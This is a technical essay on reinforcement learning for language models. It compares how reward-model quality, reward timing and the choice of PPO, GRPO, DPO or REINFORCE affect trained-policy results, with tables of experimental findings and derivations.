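Very bad rewards did make a difference. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three bad reward models on reversed preferences. One scored 21.9 on the benchmark, close to guessing, and its policy finished at 54.2, almost exactly where it had started. This nearly uninformative reward therefore didn't improve the policy, whereas coin-flip rewards improved Qwen's maths. Another reward model scored 6.1, so it usually preferred a bad response, and its policy fell to 38.0.

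Surprisingly, the higher-scoring reward models in the second row of the table produced worse policies. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model, but different developers did the later training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Tulu-based one scored 67.9 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 60.4. Two Llama-based ones scored 72.9 and 71.9, but their policies reached only 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the reward model's base lowered the policy's score by 4.6 to 5.9 points, which is most of the gain available from PPO.

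Changing the preference data lowered the score less. PPO with a Tulu-based reward model trained only on the Skywork preference collection, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO runs, produced a policy that scored 58.5. The same recipe with Tulu's own preferences added produced one that scored 60.4.

Without the three deliberately bad rewards, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. Choosing the top scorer among the remaining 14 would have produced the worst policy. Malik and colleagues found a similarly weak link to PPO results on other reward-model benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to their benchmark.

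### The same rewards without training

Best-of-N sampling is a useful control because it uses the reward but changes no weights. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used 113 reward models to select from the same answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

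Nothing in this procedure depends on a critic, a clipping range or a KL coefficient. If two rewards choose equally well but train unequal policies, the cause must lie in something that only training uses, such as the spacing of the scores or their reliability on outputs that the starting model rarely writes. Best-of-N can't move far from the starting model. To be chosen, an output must first appear among the N samples, so

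$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}(y\mid x)\;\leq\;N\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

and best-of-16 can make no output more than 16 times as probable as before. PPO has no such fixed limit.

This control narrows down what went wrong with the Llama-based rewards. They were the best of all 17 at choosing among the starting model's answers, so the problem must have arisen during training. They may have had low reward variance on the training prompts, or they may have scored the outputs that the policy moved towards inaccurately. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might have pulled the policy in an unhelpful direction. They reran training with these rewards and $\beta$ lowered to 0.0325, but the gap remained and they did not identify the cause.

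The 0.87 correlation should also be read with some care, because correlations tend to be higher when the models compared vary widely in quality. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.72, but it drops to 0.35 without the weakest one. Malik and colleagues also used a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked.

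### An earlier exchange of four reward models

Ivison and colleagues had seen a similar plateau in 2024. They trained Tulu 2 13B with PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using reward models of two sizes. For each size, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's preferences alone and another on a mixture of six datasets. The starting model averaged 56.8 over their benchmarks.

| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
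|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The gains from best-of-16 differ by 4.5 points, while the averages after PPO differ by 1.2. The two columns cover different sets of benchmarks, since best-of-16 makes sense only where the model writes a long answer, but that alone can't explain such a large contrast.

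Replacing the small UltraFeedback reward model with the large one raised the GSM8K score by 5 points. GSM8K is half of one of six categories, so this gain contributed about 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise in the average. The GSM8K gain may be due to chance. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, as they would be with a sample of 200 questions, and with so few questions a 5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

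The average also hides a change in chat quality. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, PPO with the large reward model trained on the mixture scored about 5 points higher than PPO with the other rewards, but its overall average was second lowest. The models seem to have learned somewhat different things from these rewards, with effects that largely cancelled out in the average.

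The benefit of a better reward depended on the training prompts. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own practice questions, their best policy used a 70B reward model and reached 62%, compared with 46% for the starting model. The small UltraFeedback reward model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A strong reward model may therefore have an advantage only when the training prompts require one.

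### A reward for length alone

If better reward models add so little, a much cruder signal might do almost as well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried one that ignored content altogether:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the output is exactly $L$ tokens long. They set $L$ between 120 and 250 and trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings: WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences based on upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with AI-generated preferences). The table gives each system's win rate against the starting model and, in brackets, its average output length in tokens.

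| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of 8 outputs, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the learned and length rewards are indistinguishable.

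The learned rewards themselves depended largely on length. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after ordinary PPO, only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also retrained the WebGPT reward model on pairs balanced for length, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

The other half of the explanation is the judges, a panel of prompted language models that Singhal and colleagues warn may favour long answers. If it does, any reward that lengthens the output will look good. Length alone was enough, or nearly enough, to win the judges' preference on Stack, but not on WebGPT or RLCD. On those two datasets, picking the longest of eight outputs produced longer answers than PPO with the length reward did, yet the judges hardly preferred them to the starting model's answers,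 if at all.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the length reward worked because of the KL penalty. Padding and repetition would take the policy far from its starting point, so adding relevant detail was the way to write more with the smallest penalty. When they removed the penalty, the length reward's win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Part of the improvement usually credited to a learned reward therefore came from the rest of the PPO objective.

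The two rewards may have carried different information even though the win rates were equal. The experiment did not include human judges or a judge that checked facts, either of which might have revealed a difference between the two systems.

### Human and simulated preferences

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train LLaMA 7B separately on preferences from crowdworkers, from GPT-4 with a single prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the pool's choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

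| Source of preferences | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

GPT-4's choices matched the crowdworkers' majority vote 65% of the time, and an individual crowdworker's choices matched it 66% of the time. By that measure the two sources were about equally good, but the policies trained on them ended 5 points apart. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the gap is probably real. The crowdworkers' preferences also had an advantage, because the same group judged the finished models. A policy that had picked up their particular tastes, including a taste for longer answers, would do well with them.

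Results from the noisy pool show more clearly that the choice of judge matters. When simulated annotators judged, the policy trained on the pool's preferences beat Davinci003 46.8% of the time, 10 percentage points more than the starting model. With human judges, the improvement vanished. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because Dubois and colleagues had tuned PPO on the same pool. The GPT-4 and noisy-pool policies came from different training steps, 30 and 40 respectively, so the comparison between them is not perfectly matched.

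### The same reward at different times

The timing of the reward can also change. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) started from a Llama-3-8B chat model and built a reward for each token from the log ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model. A small reward model added a score at the end of the output. They then moved the token rewards around without changing their sum.

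| How the reward arrived | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| All at the end of the output | 21.1 | 13.1 |

Both benchmarks use AI judges and correct their scores for length or style. Each complete output earns the same total reward in all three rows, so the rewards have the same accuracy, variance and optimal policy. Even so, delivering the reward earlier raised scores by about 6 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

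With a perfect critic, the timing would make no difference at all. Let $U_t$ be the sum of the token rewards that the output has earned before token $t$, and let $V$ be the ideal prediction of what is still to come. If everything arrives at the end, the ideal critic must predict $U_t+V(s_t)$, because the earlier rewards are still owed. With $\gamma=1$, the prediction error that PPO turns into advantages is then

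$$\delta_t^{\text{end}}=\big[U_{t+1}+V(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[U_t+V(s_t)\big]=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\delta_t^{\text{token}}$$

because $U_{t+1}-U_t$ is just $r_t$. The advantages would be identical. Real critics make errors, and early rewards spare them some of the work of finding out which tokens mattered. The gap of 6 or 7 points is thus a property of this reward combined with PPO's imperfect critic, and it might shrink with a better one.

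Zhong and colleagues also ran a version that kept the token rewards but subtracted their sum at the last token. The total reward then equaled the small reward model's score, so the DPO model did not affect which outputs counted as best. This version scored 27.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Ordinary PPO, which used a larger reward model and gave the whole score at the end, scored 19.5.

### Step-level rewards in 2026

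Token rewards taken from a DPO model are easy to produce, but rewards for steps of reasoning usually need a model that can tell a sound step from a faulty one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such models. It used GRPO, so its results don't show how well PPO's critic would have worked. Training with only a check of the final answer raised the policy's average on six maths benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. The step-level rewards were used only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong, which would otherwise have given GRPO no training signal.

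The results ranged from 59.0% to 65.4%. Four of the seven step-level rewards did worse than the answer check alone, and one erased the entire gain from training. The best result came from Gan and colleagues' own method, which estimates at each step whether the reasoning has gone wrong or recovered from an earlier mistake. Its 2.4-point lead over the answer check is fragile because it comes entirely from the AIME competition problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five benchmarks, accuracy was slightly lower on average.

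Best-of-N predicted the results of training poorly here too, though in the opposite way from RewardBench 2. Five of the seven reward models scored between 73.4% and 74.4% at choosing answers, but the policies trained with them ranged from 61.1% to 65.4%. When Gan and colleagues trained their own reward model without labels for individual steps, its best-of-N score fell by 0.2 points and the score after reinforcement learning fell by 3.8. This is probably because best-of-N used only the score at the final step, while reinforcement learning used the score at every step.

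### Is there a threshold?

The plateaus in Malik's and Ivison's results could mean that reward quality hardly matters above a modest standard, or that the experiments could not detect its effects.

The best evidence for a threshold is that the nine matched reward models differed in quality, yet PPO brought every policy to about 60. When the reward models were used for best-of-16 selection, the answers they chose averaged from 48.0 to 53.8, so the weaker ones were worse at recognising good answers. A possible explanation is that a single wrong score can make best-of-N select a wrong answer on a test question, whereas PPO shapes the policy's general behaviour over thousands of prompts, across which random scoring errors largely cancel. Systematic errors do not cancel, but reward models with the same ancestry and similar data may share most of them. This would also explain why changing the ancestry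 made such a difference, although nobody has tested it.

However, Ai2's DPO model reached 60.3 without a separate reward model. When such different methods stop at the same level, the limit may be in the starting model, the prompts or the benchmarks. Preference training hardly changes scores on some benchmarks. When Ivison and colleagues trained on 14 preference datasets with DPO, the scores for factual knowledge stayed within a point of each other. Including such a benchmark in an average shrinks the measured differences between rewards.

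Short training can also hide differences between rewards, because a reward's accuracy matters more in longer runs. Picking the best checkpoint hides any later decline that a worse reward causes. When Ivison and colleagues trained for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while GSM8K scores fell, so how good a reward looked depended on both the benchmark and when training stopped.

The measure of reward quality may be at fault too. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, used the term "objective mismatch" for the unproven assumption that a reward model's score tracks how good the policy is on other evaluations. Newer work suggests that better measures can recover part of the link:

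- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before judging. Their accuracy lay between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.947.
- *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how easily changes in the input upset a reward model. The rank correlation between this weakness and the policy's performance under similar changes was −0.881.
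- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on individual users' preferences and reports a closer link to results from both best-of-N and PPO than other benchmarks had.

In each case the researchers had proposed the measure themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing. But no measure could predict the results this well if all rewards above some threshold worked equally well. The 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues compared also produced different results, though with RLOO rather than PPO.

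The case for a threshold therefore holds only for reward models from the policy's own family, over fairly short runs, and on averages of general benchmarks. Outside those conditions, replacing one respectable reward model with another lowered scores by up to 6 points under the same PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to fit the recipe of the highest-scoring reward model into their own training set-up rather than download the model itself.

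## What happens when the reward is kept and the algorithm changes?

Changing only the algorithm can affect performance as much as changing only the reward, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one set of maths experiments with the same reward, starting model and problems, PPO finished between 2.7 points ahead of GRPO and 2.0 points behind it. The gap depended on the batch size (the number of outputs used for each update) and on how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

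### A matched comparison of PPO and GRPO

Wei and colleagues at Scale AI ran those experiments as part of a study of more than 1,200 training runs. In each comparison, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same batch size and maximised the same objective. For language models, this objective had no KL penalty, and a mask replaced PPO's usual clipping. The mask excluded any token whose probability had fallen below half, or risen above five times, its value when the policy generated it. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

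| | Control | Maths | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Swing up a pendulum, or make a simulated animal run (HalfCheetah) | Solve problems with a known answer | Complete jobs on a computer by typing commands |
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Reward, given at the end | Overall performance, rescaled | Right or wrong | Score on hidden tests |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
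| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The one remaining difference was that a PPO batch covered more prompts, because PPO used one output per prompt while GRPO needs several, usually 16 here. Wei and colleagues checked the gradients at a batch size of 4,096 and found that other group sizes would have made little difference.

### How a critic trades noise for bias

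A single reward at the end of a long output gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. If the policy makes a bad step and then reaches the right answer by luck, the bad step gets credit. These errors cancel out over many outputs, but in a small batch they add a lot of noise to the gradient.

A critic reduces the noise in two ways. Subtracting its prediction from the reward removes the part the policy was expected to earn anyway. PPO can also judge a token by how the critic's prediction changes soon afterwards, instead of waiting for the final outcome, which depends on every random choice still to come. This second technique, called bootstrapping, introduces bias. If the critic overrates confident-sounding text, PPO will credit confident-sounding tokens however large the batch is.

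The parameter $\lambda$ controls the amount of bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues set it to $1-1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the output length. This gives the actual outcome a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for the first token of a long output, which is about 0.005% with $\alpha=0.1$, 14% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% with $\alpha=1.5$.

To compare the methods, they looked at the direction of the gradient. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that 1 means exactly the right direction. Let $\nu$, the noise scale, be the variance of the gradient from a single output divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ outputs, the expected cosine is roughly

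$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot lift the result above $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, while a PPO variant that relies heavily on its critic has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$. With 256 outputs per batch, PPO's expected cosine is 0.47 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 65,536 outputs, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.97. The lead changes at

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k-1},\qquad k=\Big(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\Big)^2$$

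which is about 5,700 here. If PPO relied less on its critic and had $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1{,}500$, the lead would not change until about 21,600.

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues checked this account against a nearly exact gradient, estimated from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the cosines well. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was always less accurate than GRPO's, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, its accuracy fell during training, so the gap between the two algorithms can also depend on when in training it is measured.

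### Where the lead changed

Wei and colleagues counted a method as leading if its score was higher by more than two standard errors. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO led or tied.

| Task | $\alpha=0.1$ (heavy bootstrapping) | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ (light bootstrapping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
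| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
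| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches when the task was longer. With one bounded reward at the end, every extra action adds a random term to the gradient, and the upper limit on the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum as the task length increased from 5 to 200 actions, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) provides independent support, finding that simple substitutes for a critic could not match PPO's critic in long control tasks. The substitutes did better when failed attempts ended early, which separated failures from successes.

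HalfCheetah is also more complex than Pendulum, with six controls instead of one, and it favoured PPO more at every length. But the two tasks differ in other ways, as do maths and terminal work, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of complexity. The terminal results are the least certain because they come from a single training seed, and their standard errors cover only repeated tests of the same trained models.

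### No single algorithm effect

For the language models, PPO's lead over GRPO in percentage points was as follows:

| Task and batch size | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Maths, 64 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Maths, 256 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Maths, 1,024 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Maths, 4,096 | −1.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Terminal, 128 | not tested | +4.7 | +2.9 |
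| Terminal, 512 | not tested | +4.6 | +5.9 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | not tested | +0.2 | −0.4 |

A paper could report any of these numbers as the effect of switching from GRPO to PPO. Batch size mattered more than the choice of algorithm. GRPO's maths score rose from 40.3% with batches of 4 to 48.3% with batches of 1,024. However, the number of updates was fixed, so the run with the larger batches also used 256 times as many outputs.

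The comparison between PPO and GRPO also changes when they get equal compute instead of equal batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 did about as well as GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less compute. Model size may matter too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms reverses between smaller and larger models.

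Wei and colleagues used only one reward for each task, so they could not measure how the reward affects the crossover. Their formula suggests it should. Suppose a checker makes random errors that shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers to 0.7 of its true size. The squared length of the average gradient falls by about half. If the spread of individual gradients stays the same, the noise scale doubles for both methods, and so does the batch size at which GRPO matches PPO. At batch sizes between the old and new crossover points, the noisier reward would make PPO better than GRPO.

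One of their side experiments shows that the form of the reward can matter when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward and 16 outputs, this standard deviation is at least 0.24 whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers, so the division can't enlarge advantages much. With graded rewards, the standard deviation has no such minimum. In the 25-action Pendulum task, the standard deviations of different groups came to differ by a factor of more than 600. Dividing by them gave as much weight to starting positions where almost nothing was left to learn as to the most useful ones, and GRPO with the division fell behind GRPO without it.

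### PPO and DPO

An earlier dispute concerned PPO and DPO, which trains on stored preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the preference pairs:

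$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the reference policy.

In principle, DPO and PPO have the same optimum. To see how close each came to it, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and was also used to label the better output in each pair. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and other methods, varying how far the policy could move from its starting point, and regularly measured the true reward and the KL divergence.

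Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. DPO also beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's score, in both PPO implementations they tried, so a poor reward model can't explain PPO's result. DPO had less information, since it learned only which output in each pair was preferred. The researchers suggested that PPO did worse because it is difficult to train a critic to predict the expected reward.

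The experiment showed that the algorithm had a real effect, but only for those versions of PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with PPO at a batch size of 64, then made three changes, one after another. The table shows the results for dialogue, scored by a separate reward model, and for introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark, with five attempts at each problem.

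| Version of PPO | Dialogue score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The programming reward was 10 if the code passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and it never changed. With this nearly perfect reward, basic PPO cut the model's success rate by more than half, while the final version of PPO improved on the starting model. The same changes to PPO made almost no difference to dialogue. Someone who tried only basic PPO might have concluded that unit tests are a harmful reward, while preferences are a good one. The dialogue and programming models differed in size and training, so the reward isn't the only possible reason for the contrast.

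With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on dialogue, and on APPS it beat a version of DPO that used newly generated outputs. Its benefit on APPS grew with model size. Compared with the starting model, PPO's solve rate on introductory problems was 0.6 points lower at 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points higher at 13 billion and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion.

Xu and colleagues also found that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an output that nobody has judged, because the loss compares only the outputs in the dataset. PPO generates its own outputs, and the KL penalty applies to them directly.

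Neither PPO nor DPO is consistently better. PPO scored only 0.7 points higher on average in Ivison and colleagues' comparison on five datasets, and it scored lower than DPO on both tasks in the later benchmark of seventeen algorithms.

### PPO and REINFORCE

A second dispute was about whether PPO is needlessly complicated. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that a language model has already learned to concentrate its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are not very noisy. Accepting bias to reduce the noise further would then be a bad trade. They compared PPO with versions of REINFORCE, using the same reward model for every method in each setting. GPT-4 judged the results against reference answers:

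| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Basic policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that the basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate, although the differences in their table range from 2.8 to 20.3. This method is PPO without clipping and with $\lambda$ set to 1. It still subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, so the gap does not show that critics are useless. In a separate test, removing clipping from PPO did no harm, but the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$, which made PPO bootstrap more.

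The 20-point gap calls for some caution because PPO's answers in that case averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the basic policy gradient, and AI judges often favour longer answers. PPO's settings may also have been unsuitable.

Wei and colleagues' results partly support the argument. Heavy bootstrapping did worst with large batches, and in the control tasks PPO with no bootstrapping did about as well as PPO with a little. But critics still helped with small batches and long tasks, where noise is a bigger problem. In the Llama dialogue runs, the REINFORCE and PPO answers averaged about 60 tokens or fewer, whereas a terminal task could fill 65,536 tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues may therefore have been right about short chat answers, but their conclusion may not apply to long tasks.

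### When PPO stops improving

PPO can also level off while the reward could still guide further improvement. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that the loss PPO calculates from each batch can become a poor guide to the true objective late in training. The remaining improvements are then small compared with the sampling error, so a large policy change mostly fits noise in the batch, and the policy keeps changing without improving.

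They illustrate this with ordinary gradient descent on a simple problem, minimising the sum of squares of 50 numbers when every gradient contains random noise. With step size $\eta$, the typical distance from the minimum eventually settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\,\eta}{4(1-\eta)}}$$

The distance at the plateau is 0.5 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.15 for a step size of 0.01. The gradient is right on average in both cases, so the plateau comes entirely from steps that are too large for the noise. Averaging each gradient over four times as many samples would halve the distance.

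Such a plateau is easy to mistake for the effect of a weak reward. Suppose two rewards contain equally useful information, but one produces noisier gradients. With identical PPO settings, the policy trained with the noisier gradients will level off sooner, and its lower final score will make its reward look less informative.

Beukman and colleagues tested whether step size was causing a plateau on a task where one policy had to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. They reloaded a policy that had levelled off and continued training with the same reward but a stronger pull towards earlier policies, which made each round's change smaller. Learning resumed at once, and the policy eventually did as well as one trained with the stronger pull from the start. When they weakened the pull on a good policy, its performance fell to the lower plateau. Tuning the learning rate could not make up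 for changing the policy too much in each round, but larger batches made plateaus less likely.

In a language-model experiment, the same test would require tracking both the proxy reward and the ground-truth score after the restart. If both start rising again, the old settings were limiting the policy. If only the proxy rises, the reward itself is the more likely problem. If neither rises, the policy may have learned all it can from the reward, but it may also have stopped producing new kinds of output. The test could help explain why nine of Malik and colleagues' reward models all produced policies that scored about 60, even though the reward models differed in quality.

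Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent rewards, whereas language models often get a single reward at the end of a long output. They think their findings may apply more widely, partly because a large study of reinforcement learning compute for language models also found that bigger batches raised final performance. Anyone using the test to compare two rewards would need to restart both policies, since the one with the higher score may have levelled off early too.

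## How can a small difference in reward grow during training?

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training examples, whereas in supervised learning they are fixed. A reward that improves the policy slightly faster therefore also changes what the policy learns from next. Later batches contain more good outputs to reinforce, and sometimes kinds of output that a policy improving more slowly has not yet produced. This feedback loop can make small differences between rewards grow or shrink. In the simplest model of the loop, they first grow and then shrink.

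### The odds calculation

Suppose every output is either good or bad, and the reward for a good one is higher by $\Delta$. An idealised update picks the new policy that earns the most reward after paying a KL cost for moving away from the current policy. This is the same kind of problem as the overall PPO objective, so the solution has the same form, with the current policy $\pi_k$ in place of the reference policy and a step size $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. As *Rate or Fate?* derives it,

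$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A_k(x,y)\big)$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage. Let $s_k$ be the success rate, the total probability of good outputs. Dividing it by the total probability of bad outputs removes $Z_k$ and leaves

$$\frac{s_{k+1}}{1-s_{k+1}}=e^{\eta\Delta}\,\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Each step multiplies the odds of a good output by the same factor, $e^{\eta\Delta}$. Two policies might both start at a 1% success rate, with $\eta\Delta$ equal to 0.10 under one reward and 0.08 under the other. A checker would cause this difference if it wrongly rejected a random tenth of good answers and wrongly accepted a random tenth of bad ones, because these errors shrink the average reward gap to 0.8 of its true size.

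| Steps | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.08 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 20 | 7% | 5% | 2 |
| 50 | 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97% | 3 |

The gap in success rate grows from 2 points to 24 and then shrinks to 3, although its cause never changes. The slower policy always needs 25% more steps than the faster one to reach a given success rate. For example, it reaches 50% at about step 57, and the faster one at about step 46. This delay produces a large gap only while both curves are steep, because scores change little over the extra steps when the curves are nearly flat.

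### How far PPO departs from the calculation

The ideal update changes probabilities directly, whereas PPO follows a gradient in the network's weights. *Rate or Fate?* works out the difference for a very simple policy with a single adjustable logit. With a plain policy gradient, the log odds rise at a rate of $\eta\Delta\,s(1-s)$ instead of $\eta\Delta$. The extra factor is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is only about 0.01 at a 1% success rate. If the reward is exactly right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation softens the factor to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. These equations imply the following training times, in units of $1/(\eta\Delta)$:

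| Update | From 1% to 2% | From 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Policy gradient with GRPO's scaling | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Plain policy gradient | 51 | 108 |

With the plain gradient, getting from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the training time. A small early advantage, such as partial credit or a slightly better starting model, can therefore save much more training than the ideal calculation suggests.

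PPO on a real network matches none of the three rows. It usually scales advantages over a batch of many prompts, and it adjusts weights that all outputs share, so learning one answer also changes others. *Rate or Fate?* derives that clipping leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, but only if the steps are small compared with the clipping range. The calculation is useful for the shape of the curves but can't predict the size of the gap in a particular PPO run.

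A KL penalty towards the starting model can stop the gap between two policies from closing. In the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, the final odds of the higher-reward response are its starting odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. If that response starts at 1% and the two policies are trained with reward gaps of 1 and 0.8, they would settle at 99.6% and 97% with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.2$, they would settle at 60% and 36%, and further training would not bring them together.

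### Problems that give no signal yet

If every output for a prompt fails, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so training has no basis for favoring one over another. A policy that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 outputs. At a success rate of 3.5%, the chance is 43%. The two models in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation task started at roughly these success rates, and only the model with the higher rate learned from exact matches alone. *Rate or Fate?* derives the limiting case, in which an output with zero probability stays at zero.

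This gives a small advantage in reward another way to grow. If skills carry over between problems, a policy that improves faster on moderately hard problems starts solving harder ones sooner and gets a training signal from them, while the other policy may still fail them every time. Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit can remove this barrier, so policies trained with two rewards that both give useful partial credit should diverge less in this way.

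### Loss of variety

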